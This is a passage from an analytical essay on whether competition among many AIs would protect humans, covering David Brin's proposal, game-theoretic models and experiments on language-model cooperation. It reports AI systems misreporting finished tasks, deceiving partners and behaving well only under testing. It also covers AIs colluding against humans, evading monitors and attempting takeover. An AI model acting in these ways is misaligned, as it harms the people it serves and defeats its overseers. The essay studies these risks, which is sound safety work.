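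If people asked for only 1 per cent of the resources, the condition would be much easier to meet. The AI would expect to get 99f by keeping its promise, so f would need to be only slightly larger than t. People with a little insight into the AI might therefore be able to make a modest deal with it. But if the AI could imitate an honest one perfectly, f and t would be equal, and it would still break its promise.

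The same sceptics argue that people who understood an AI well enough to rely on its promise could probably use that knowledge to build an AI that wanted to treat them well, and so would not need the deal. This is less certain, because checking that an AI will keep one promise might be easier than giving it good goals. But people would also have to make sure the AI understood what they wanted it to do with their share, which brings back much of the problem of giving it good goals.

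### Two fair bargains that do not fit together

A deal can fail even when both sides could keep their promises, because they may disagree about what is fair. In the first example, humans expect 60 units from war and the AI expects 20. A deal would save the 20 units that war destroys. One fair rule is to split this saving equally, which gives humans 70 and the AI 30. Another is to divide all 100 units in proportion to what each side expects from war, which gives humans 75 and the AI 25. Both sides do better under either rule than in a war, and neither rule is obviously irrational. But if humans insist on 75 and the AI insists on 30, their demands add up to 105 units when only 100 are available.

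Binding commitments could make this worse. If each side bound itself to its own rule before learning what the other had done, neither could give way, and they would fight. They could instead agree to toss a coin between the two rules, but the AI might want a coin toss while humans wanted to split the difference, or each side might want different rules included in the toss. They would then need a way to choose between those methods, and could disagree about that too.

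Humans could accept 70, since that is better than the 60 they expect from war. But if the AI knew they would accept anything above 60, it would offer them 61. To avoid this, they might sometimes refuse an offer they considered unfair. The AI gets 25 if it offers them 75, 30 if it offers 70 and they accept, and 20 if there is a war. If humans accept an offer of 70 half the time, the AI expects 25 from either offer, so it gains nothing by making the lower one. But an AI that sincerely thought 70 was fair might offer it anyway, and there would then be a 50 per cent chance of war.

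## Would competition among many AIs protect humans?

A promise from an AI gives people little protection if nobody is strong enough to enforce it. In his WIRED essay, Brin proposes that other AIs do the enforcing. He argues that soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch AIs that cheat or lie, so people should have them watch one another. If this worked, it could protect people even if his prediction about what AIs will value is wrong.

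### The parts of the proposal

Brin thinks people usually imagine advanced AI in one of three forms: a tool of a few companies or governments, a swarm of programs that copy themselves everywhere, or a single system that controls everything. He likens these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. None of them allows real rivalry between AIs, so he wants powerful AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength.

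Brin proposes that each AI have a registered name and keep a small core of itself, which he calls a soul kernel, in one particular piece of hardware. The rest of it could run anywhere. Customers or rivals could contact the core to check which AI they were dealing with. This should stop AIs from misbehaving anonymously. Brin doubts that a registration code alone would be enough, because a clever AI could forge one.

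He expects people, companies and friendly AIs to enforce the rule by refusing to do business with any AI that fails the check. He thinks a boycott could spread faster than a law and would work even though some countries and firms opt out of regulation when it suits them. But firms can opt out of a boycott too. A firm that quietly hires an unregistered AI at half the price keeps all the savings but bears only part of the risk. At first, data centre owners would probably have to refuse to run unregistered AIs, and governments would have to punish owners who ran them anyway.

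Equal strength is meant to stop any one AI from overpowering the others. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, suggests that AIs that grow larger and behave well should earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller AIs that can keep competing fairly. He admits this could be tricky. A large AI might prefer to stay large, so someone would need the power to force it to split, as competition authorities sometimes do with companies.

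Rewards for exposing misconduct, such as extra memory and processing power, are needed because people will not be able to follow what AIs do. Brin sees no need to list every offence in advance, and he declines to design the courts. But somebody has to judge whether accusations are true, or an AI could earn rewards by making false ones. Human judges would have to do this at first. People could grant the rewards as long as they owned the computers. The rewards would also make the AIs less equal, since the best informer would end up with the most processing power.

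A reader of Brin's blog warned that rivalry between AIs could become an arms race without rules and referees, and Brin agreed. He wants politics to supply the rules, so that cheats can't rewrite them in their own favour. Elected governments would have to begin this process, and AIs might join it later as citizens. That is another reason to make them separate individuals, because an election makes no sense if some voters can copy themselves.

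### Would AIs inform on one another?

Rivals do not always protect the weak. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided Poland among themselves until no Polish state was left. AIs might make a similar arrangement at humans' expense. It would be positive-sum for the AIs, as price-fixing was for the two language models in the study Wright described.

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AIs could come to rely on one another's favours and reputations, while humans would have little to offer in return. He warns that helping AIs cooperate would be catastrophic if they colluded against humans.

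Brin's rewards are a way to break up such plots. Suppose ten AIs could take 100 units from people and share them equally. Each would get 10, so a reward of more than 10 should tempt one of them to inform on the others. Competition authorities already use this method when they let off the first member of a cartel to confess.

The method works on cartels because each firm wants its own profit. If all ten AIs want the same paperclips made, each values the whole 100 units, whoever holds them. A reward would then have to exceed 100 units to tempt any of them, which is more than people stand to lose from the plot. Mohseni notes that copies of one model, or AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party. This is a problem for Brin's plan to split large AIs into smaller ones. If the new AIs kept the old one's goal, they would have no reason to inform on one another.

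AIs with different goals may also stay silent if they continue to benefit from collusion. Patience can make an AI cooperate with people, but it can just as easily make AIs collude against them. Suppose each AI gets 3 units per period while they collude, and 1 per period after any of them informs. To an AI with a discount factor of 0.9, endless collusion is worth 30, while informing is worth the reward plus 9, the value of getting 1 unit in every later period. Informing is therefore the better choice only if the reward is more than 21, which is seven times what the AI gets from a single period of collusion.

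More AIs make a plot harder to keep secret, provided they differ from one another. If each of ten AIs independently has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the plot, the chance that at least one will is about 65 per cent. If they are copies that all reason the same way, the chance is still 10 per cent.

### Which AIs would spread?

Even if AIs never colluded, competition could change which kinds of AI exist. Hendrycks argues that natural selection requires only that AIs differ from one another, that new AIs resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. He thinks AI development will meet all three conditions because companies copy and adapt whichever AIs work best.

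He expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour helps them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has every option the first has, plus illegal ones. It may rarely break the law, but it will get better results when it can do so without getting caught, so other companies will copy it.

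Boudry, who is much less worried about AI, grants in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that Darwinian selection produces selfish and aggressive creatures in software as well as in biology. The disagreement is over how Darwinian the selection of AIs will be. Mohseni, citing Boudry and Friederich, notes that when developers choose which AIs to keep, the process is more like domestication, which farmers have used for thousands of years to breed docile cattle.

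But a farmer can easily see which bull is dangerous. Developers can select only for the behaviour they observe, and Hendrycks points out that a capable AI may behave well only while somebody is testing it. He compares this to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Domestication should therefore work as long as developers can tell whether an AI would still behave well when nobody is testing it.

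Mohseni has a simple model of how good this detection has to be. AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned AI leaves a share x of its resources to humans and keeps the rest, while a misaligned AI leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ of what it has, so on average it loses σq. Misaligned AIs spread if

σq < x

Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10 per cent of their resources (x = 0.1), and monitors catch 40 per cent of misaligned AIs (q = 0.4) and take half of what they have (σ = 0.5). A misaligned AI then loses 20 per cent of its resources on average and keeps 80 per cent. An aligned AI keeps 90 per cent, so it grows faster and the misaligned AIs die out.

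In Brin's proposal, however, the monitors are AIs too. Mohseni assumes that misaligned AIs don't report one another, so detection gets worse as they become more common. If they make up a share z of all AIs, the chance of catching one falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × (1 − z):

| Misaligned share of AIs | Chance of detection | A misaligned AI keeps | An aligned AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
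| 50% | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The tipping point is at one half. In general, it is at

z = 1 − x/(σq₀)

where q₀ is the chance of detection when misaligned AIs are very rare. With these numbers, that is 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. Below it, misaligned AIs die out, and above it, they take over.

The tipping point would drop to 20 per cent if AIs got better at hiding and q₀ fell from 0.4 to 0.25. It would drop to 25 per cent if aligned AIs left humans 0.15 instead of 0.1, because this generosity would slow the AIs' growth.

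Brin could reply that a selfish AI will still report a rival if the reward is large enough. A small change to Mohseni's model shows how much this could help. If half of the misaligned AIs report others for the reward, and the original numbers stay the same, a misaligned AI loses more than 0.1 on average unless every AI is misaligned. It always grows more slowly than an aligned one, so there is no tipping point. But this works only if misaligned AIs value the rewards more than collusion, and if somebody can take resources from an offender even when most AIs are on its side.

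Mohseni advises drawing monitors from outside the population of AIs they monitor. Brin's reason for using AIs is that humans will be too slow, which is difficult to combine with this advice. People could perhaps build separate AIs that only monitor, and choose which to keep by testing them on planted misconduct. These monitors would not have to compete for resources with the AIs they watched, but people would still have to check that the monitors were honest.

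The speed of selection among AIs also matters. Mohseni simulated a future in which AI gradually becomes more capable and less dependent on humans. People's average payoff fell below its pre-AI level three-quarters of the way along this path when the mix of AIs stayed the same, but only 29 per cent of the way along with fast selection. The exact figures depend on the parameter values he chose, but faster selection always brought this drop sooner.

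### What rivalry does to the price of human help

While AIs need people's help, competition among AIs can greatly benefit people. In the earlier example, a single AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people about a twentieth of all resources if they had no better alternative. That is half of what they need to be as well off as before AI. If several AIs competed for people's help, and each could produce 80 per cent of its full output without it, people's share would rise to a fifth.

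AIs competing for people's help would bid no more than that help was worth to them, because at that price the winning bidder already gains nothing. As AIs came to need people less, the highest bid would fall towards zero, however many AIs were bidding.

### One dominant AI or many?

Competition might also protect people who have nothing to sell. If one AI dominates, their survival depends on what it wants, but if there are several, an AI planning an attack has to consider how the others will respond. Hendrycks compares this to the way groups of humans band together against a would-be tyrant, and thinks an alliance of AIs and humans may be the best defence against an AI that seeks power. He adds that the alliance would be useless against an AI stronger than all the others combined.

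Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), suggests that some AIs might stop a rival from exterminating humans simply because the rival would gain more from the extermination than they would. This is plausible, but the protection would last only until the AIs agreed on how to divide what humans had, as Poland's neighbours did when they partitioned it.

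In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. A single dominant AI would then have a 90 per cent chance of being misaligned. Among 50 independent AIs, five would be aligned on average, and there would be only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) that none were. The aligned AIs could defend people's interests. People might also have some influence as members of a coalition, as small countries do.

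The calculation assumes that the AIs are independent of one another. If 50 AIs came from the same developer and learned from the same data, they might all be aligned or all be misaligned, and the risk to people would be almost the same as with one AI.

A few aligned AIs might also lose their influence. Mohseni shows that if several AIs care about humans, each would rather another AI gave up resources for human welfare. The AIs that care most end up giving up theirs, so they grow more slowly than those that keep everything. In a version of his model without sanctions, if even one AI with resources cares too little, humans eventually get no more than the share that would leave them as well off as they were before AI, and perhaps less.

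Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that many AIs might fight long wars that kill human bystanders. If such wars were likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single AI could be safer. They tentatively prefer many AIs, which seems reasonable if the AIs are diverse and rarely fight.

It is less clear that there would be many. Suppose the first powerful AI needs A days to prepare an attack that would permanently disable any undefended rival. A second AI reaches the same stage L days later and needs D days to prepare its defence. In their simplest model, the first AI ends up alone if

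A < L + D

If the first AI needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI that is 15 days behind needs 3 days to prepare its defence, the second AI is safe by day 18. But if the attack takes 6 days to prepare and the second AI is 60 days behind, the first AI wins before the second can respond.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that the second AI will lag the first by more time than an attack takes, and that a defence will take longer to prepare than an attack, partly because an attacker on a computer network needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. Either would leave one AI in control. So the rough equality that Brin wants may never arise unless people keep the leading AI from getting far ahead, or prepare defences before that AI arrives.

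### An AI that fears its own helpers

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) gives a reason why even an AI with no rivals might not seek power. In its model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. A paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, starts out weak and can improve only by switching on other AIs that specialise in particular tasks. To become powerful, it would have to switch on a specialist in gaining power. That specialist could then take everything the maximiser has, so the maximiser has a reason not to switch it on.

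That specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maximiser and would want power, not paperclips. It would take the maximiser's resources and use them to gain more power, so nobody would make any paperclips. An intelligent maximiser would foresee this and never switch the specialist on. It would still use AIs that specialise in research, because it could withhold resources from them if they disobeyed. It would therefore remain weak and get what it needs through trade, which would leave people no worse off.

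The idea is attractive because if people can't control something stronger than themselves, perhaps the AI they built can't either. Hendrycks likewise expects AIs that delegate work to have trouble with their delegates, as chief executives do with departments that put their own survival first.

But an AI might take the risk without being certain that it could control the specialist. If an obedient specialist would bring it four times as many paperclips as trade, and a disobedient one none, it will switch the specialist on once the chance of obedience is above 25 per cent, as with the takeover in the earlier example. A very capable AI might be much better than people at building obedient assistants. It might also be able to make itself stronger without a separate specialist. Gans leaves open whether an AI could do this while keeping its original goal, and accepts that the danger returns if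 it could.

Gans's model also has only one AI, and competition could remove the caution he hopes for. If there were a second AI that wanted stamps, each might worry that the other would switch on a power specialist first. An AI that expected to lose everything if that happened would have little to lose by taking the same risk. Hendrycks describes military leaders who may use autonomous weapons despite seeing a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, because they are certain to lose the war without them.

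### Who decides which AIs win?

Competition benefits whoever decides the winner. Cafés compete to please customers because customers' money keeps them open, and opposing lawyers compete to persuade a judge who works for neither of them. The AIs in Brin's proposal would have a similar reason to serve people if people, or monitors that people could trust, decided which AIs got more processing power. If the AIs decided this themselves, they would compete just as hard to please one another.

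Competition can restrain AIs only if no AI, and no group of AIs with a common goal, is strong enough to defeat everyone else. An AI also has to gain more by informing on a plot than by joining it, and has to expect that leaving people nothing would lose it more than it saved. People could work towards these conditions while they still control the computers, for example by having different developers build AIs in different ways, slowing down any AI that gets far ahead, and rewarding informers well.

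In Mohseni's example, whether a misaligned AI should leave people anything depends on how common misaligned AIs are, not on what it thinks of open societies. If they are rare, it will keep about 80 per cent of its resources, and would do better to leave people their tenth. If three-quarters of AIs are misaligned, it will keep 95 per cent, and would do better to leave people nothing. These figures are the same for an AI that agrees with everything Brin has written about the Enlightenment and one that has never heard of it. An AI that understood the monitoring better might also find it easier to avoid.

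The AIs' insight would matter more once they ran the arena themselves. Brin expects some AI to try to cheat, but writes that "there comes a point when you must trust your children". Even if the AIs kept the competition fair, premise 5 could still fail, because they might give people no say in who wins.

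## What does the behaviour of current AI systems show?

Nobody has seen what an AI would do with a real chance to overpower humanity, but researchers have had current language models play many of the games that theorists use to study cooperation. If more capable models cooperated more when it benefited them, that would support the instrumental version of Brin's prediction. If they also cooperated when it did not benefit them, they might have the kind of values that would protect people from an AI too strong to punish.

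### Does more reasoning produce more cooperation?

Several of these studies use a public goods game. Suppose four players each have £10, which they can keep or put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among them. If everyone contributes, everyone ends up with £20. But a player gets back only £5 of the £10 she puts in, so she does better by keeping her money whatever the others do.

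*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each model played a single-round public goods game 100 times. The table shows how many times each model contributed.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
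| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model with extended thinking) |

A reasoning model may also differ from an ordinary one in its training, so Li and Shirado tested the effect of reasoning within a single model, GPT-4o. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly, but 33 per cent of the time when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning.

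The reasoning models understood the game, since a selfish player who will never meet the others again should keep the money. The results are evidence against the hope that an AI becomes more generous by thinking longer, but they don't suggest that it would overlook a deal that would benefit it. Claude was an exception: it kept contributing after thinking about the game, so reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model selfish.

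Newer models seem to defect in social dilemmas even without reasoning first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on four such games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In single-round games, all six defected every time, whether or not they reasoned first. They may partly have been following instructions, since the experiment gave them selfish goals.

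### Games that repeat

One-shot games can't show whether a model understands that cooperation may benefit it in the long run. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) studied this question in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Axelrod's. They told the models the chance that the game would end after each round and instructed them to maximise their own score.

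A 10 per cent chance of ending after each round gives a discount factor of 0.9, well above the 0.5 that cooperation requires with these payoffs. The table shows how often two models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament in five phases, and the strategies that scored best in one phase had more copies in the next. Gemini cooperated when later rounds were likely enough to matter, and almost never otherwise. GPT-4o mini cooperated throughout, which badly hurt its score in the tournament with the shortest games. It died out there, while Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

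An older and weaker Gemini model cooperated 63 per cent of the time when the chance of the game ending was 10 per cent, and 47 per cent when it was 25 per cent. The newer model therefore cooperated more when cooperation was advantageous. This is some of the best evidence that a more capable AI will respond to the advantages of cooperating. But the newer model responded just as readily when those advantages disappeared. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, with fairly small models, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

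Results from other repeated games are more mixed. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of a public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its own points and sharing in what GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. However, Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, not that the game would repeat, so o1 had little reason to build a good reputation.

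In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, a copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. It could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The ordinary model Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4.

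But more reasoning did not always reduce contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran another model, o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort. It contributed 9.3 tokens at the lowest level, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest, although they ran the highest level only once. Even so, group members at the highest level earned about 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. They lost the difference by punishing one another, since each punishment cost the punisher one token and the target three.

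Brin proposes to build arenas for AIs out of methods that work for people, but these methods may not work the same way on AIs. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that eight of eleven models began a public goods game with contributions close to those of humans, but the resemblance did not last. Human groups usually contribute more when their members can pay to punish one another, but this option lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison.

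A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), models played a prisoner's dilemma while remembering different numbers of past rounds. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it remembered one round and 25 per cent when it remembered 80. Three other models almost always cooperated, however many rounds they remembered. An AI that knows more about its partners may find more reasons to trust them, or more past defections to hold against them.

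### Rules that make selfish models cooperate

The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated more when the rules changed. In one version, the same players met repeatedly. In another, players met new partners but could see how those partners had behaved before. In a third, players could let a mediator choose for them, and the mediator's choice depended on who else had used it. In the last, players could agree to contracts that set payments between them based on what each did.

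Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition became much less effective when a model had to deal with varied partners. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common, and found that this increased cooperation across these rules taken together. Most of the models' explanations included self-interest as a reason.

These results support Brin's view that competition can be tamed, at least among AIs like these. The models did not need to value open societies to cooperate, because the rules made cooperation profitable. But the experimenters enforced the contracts, and no model could bribe the mediator or take over the program that kept the score. The experiment shows what selfish AIs may do under rules they can't break, but premise 4 must also hold for an AI that can break them.

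In GovSim (2024), an earlier simulation, groups of models shared a renewable resource without this kind of help. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve it.

### The developer matters more than the model's ability

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models were similarly good at games of pure competition, such as auctions. In games of cooperation, the rate at which they cooperated ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size, generation or ability to reason. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which simulated populations of models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, also found that the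 developer was the strongest correlate of the outcome.

Capability by itself does not seem to make models cooperate. As models improved, cooperation rose at Google, from 8 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, but fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

Larger models tended to cooperate more than smaller ones from the same company. Anthropic's cheapest models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its largest about 70 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time, far more than the smaller GPT-5 Nano. This is some evidence that cooperation grows with capability. But Affonso ran only one trial of each combination for most of the largest models. Those models also played only against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while the smaller ones played against one another as well,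 so some of the difference may come from their opponents.

### What models do in the last round

Affonso's models usually knew which round of a game would be the last. That round is the closest these games come to the situation of an AI that has become too strong to punish.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87 per cent of the time in the first round of ten-round games and more than half the time through the ninth. In the tenth, it never cooperated. The explanations that Google's Gemini 3 models gave for their choices changed at the same point, from often mentioning trust and reputation to using words like "strategic" and "defect". The paperclip maximiser that traded until it was likely to win a takeover would have behaved the same way.

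Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in the first round and 57 per cent of the time in the last. People playing similar games usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as a goal in itself, but says it may not have applied the reasoning that makes a selfish player defect at the end.

Claude Opus 4.6 may also have cooperated because it was matching its opponent's last move, rather than because it valued cooperation. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time when an opponent had just cooperated, and less than 5 per cent of the time when an opponent had just defected. A simple program that copied its opponent's last move would behave in much the same way. It would cooperate in the tenth round with anyone who had cooperated in the ninth, without valuing cooperation or taking into account that the game was about to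 end.

People might welcome such a habit in an AI even if the AI had no better motive. But the habit is a response to what a partner does, and an AI that no longer needed humans might not treat them as partners. We can't tell from these experiments whether the AI would keep the habit in that case.

### Knowing that cooperation helps and then not helping

An AI might endorse cooperation and still not cooperate. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with ten copies of a model, which held different pieces of information and needed one another's pieces to complete tasks. The researchers told the copies to cooperate and to maximise the whole group's revenue. A copy kept any information it sent, so it lost nothing by sharing.

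Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 per cent as many tasks as a simple program that always asked for what it needed and always shared. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50 per cent.

A group could fail because its members would not share information or because they did not know how to ask for the right information. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues first had a program answer all requests. In this test o3 reached 95 per cent of the best possible result, so it was able to do the work. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent. It seems to have withheld information that it was instructed to share.

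This does not show that the more capable model was less willing to help than o3-mini, because o3-mini reached only 17 per cent in the same test. Across the eight models, the correlation between a measure of ability and the number of completed tasks was 0.16, which is close to zero. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the study cannot settle how capability and cooperation are related in general.

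A small reward for sharing made the unwilling models share more, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to govern AIs with incentives. But a clear instruction to cooperate had not been enough on its own.

### Bargaining in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a setting where they could do each other much greater harm. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

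The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did. They sometimes reduced their level of violence. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's action with a more violent one, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen very severe actions in both.

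GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. But the pattern resembles the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a player who will lose everything on a known date has little reason to protect its reputation beyond that date.

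Claude's announcements matched its actions 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake. Once a crisis reached the nuclear level, Claude usually went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate attempt to build trust and then exploit it. If he is right, a record of keeping small promises may be weak evidence that an AI will keep a large one, which is a problem for any plan to build trust through a long series of small trades.

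The simulation was strongly biased towards conflict. The models played rival leaders loosely based on the Cold War, some scenarios included a warning that they would lose allies if they backed down, and every game ended with a winner. Claude models were among the most cooperative in Affonso's experiments. Those were different versions from the ones in the simulation, but the contrast suggests that a model's conduct depends heavily on the role and rules it is given. An AI that cooperates well in a market might fight hard if someone put it in charge of an army.

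### Agents with real tools

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave its AI agents more freedom than any of these games did. The experiment was not a competition and did not reward the agents for winning, though Brin described it as evolution at work among competing AI agents.

Shapira and colleagues set up six AI assistants with email accounts, long-term memory and control of their own computers. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the assistants and tried to make them misbehave. Some assistants obeyed strangers, revealed private information or damaged the systems they were running on. Some passed unsafe practices to other assistants, and several said they had finished a task when they had not. But assistants also refused to help fake an email and resisted some attempts to manipulate them.

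These failures are serious, but most look like poor judgement about whom to obey and what an action would do. An assistant that gives a stranger private information because he asks for it is not trying to gain an advantage. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether evolution or competition makes AIs ruthless, and Brin's argument for taming competition needs other support.

A more worrying case came from OpenAI's agents in July 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had cooperated with one another in an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face. AIs can evidently be good at positive-sum cooperation among themselves while harming an outsider, like the two models that fixed the price of widgets.

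### Do values improve with capability?

Cooperation in a game is only an indirect sign of what a model values. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested values more directly by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they were following a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst. But the rankings were not always good, and in some cases models valued themselves above humans.

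Preferences can be consistent without being kind, like those of a man who always puts his career before his children. If models' goals become more consistent as the models grow more capable, they may pursue those goals more effectively, whatever the goals are. It is unclear how much the models' answers reveal, though, since a model that picks one outcome over another when asked might not act on that choice.

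Dishonesty also seems to persist as AI advances. Affonso cites a study by Köbis and colleagues in which AI agents complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly, while people complied with 42 per cent. Newer models were harder to correct than older ones.

Developers' own tests give mixed results. Some newer models score better on alignment than their predecessors. But in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

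Even a steady improvement in these scores would be hard to interpret. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further, for example by rewarding answers that people judge to be helpful and harmless. Companies change this second stage from one model to the next, often because the last model misbehaved. If a new model is both more capable and better behaved, its better behaviour may come from these changes rather than from its greater capability.

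To find the effect of capability alone, researchers would have to give the same safety training to models of different ability. Even then, a more capable model might score better because it learned more readily to care about what its trainers care about, or because it was better at working out which answers they want to hear. Both kinds of model would pass the test, but only the first would be safe once it had nothing to gain from passing.

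There is evidence that training can change a model's behaviour while its capability stays about the same. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the user in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a computer security class. So the flawed code was not enough by itself to change the model's wider behaviour, and it apparently mattered whether writing the code looked like deceiving someone.

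This result fits the orthogonality thesis, since a small amount of training made a capable model's conduct much worse without making it stupid. It also offers some hope to people who think a mind's values are connected. If training a model in one kind of deceit can worsen the rest of its behaviour, training it in honesty or fairness might improve the rest. But those good values would come from the training, so an equally capable AI whose developer trained it badly would not have them.

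### From these models to much more capable ones

In nearly all the games about points and tokens, a model could do its partner only limited harm. It could take 5 points instead of 3, but it could not permanently disarm the other player and keep all later points. Payne's simulation let models destroy their rivals, and they were much less accommodating there. The two kinds of game differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that the option to destroy a rival caused the change in behaviour. Still, a model that cooperates in the first kind of game may not cooperate in the second.

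The players also had fairly equal power, and their partners were mostly simple programs or other language models. No model's partner became steadily less useful to it, as humans might to an AI that was learning to do their work. The points were worth nothing outside the game. A model trained on texts about the prisoner's dilemma might also cooperate because that is the usual outcome in those texts.

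More capable AIs may also recognise when somebody is testing them. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the tenth round was informative because it did not hide what it would do once nobody could punish it. An AI that wanted people to trust it with more power would have a good reason to cooperate even in the last round of a laboratory game, because people might use its behaviour there to decide whether to trust it later.

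Better tests of today's models would not entirely remove this difficulty, because an AI's incentives can change suddenly even when its abilities grow gradually. The paperclip maximiser in the earlier example did better by trading until its chance of a successful takeover passed 25 per cent. If researchers tested it when that chance was 5, 10 and then 20 per cent, it would trade every time. They might conclude that three generations of increasingly capable AI had all proved trustworthy, even though it would attempt a takeover at 30 per cent.
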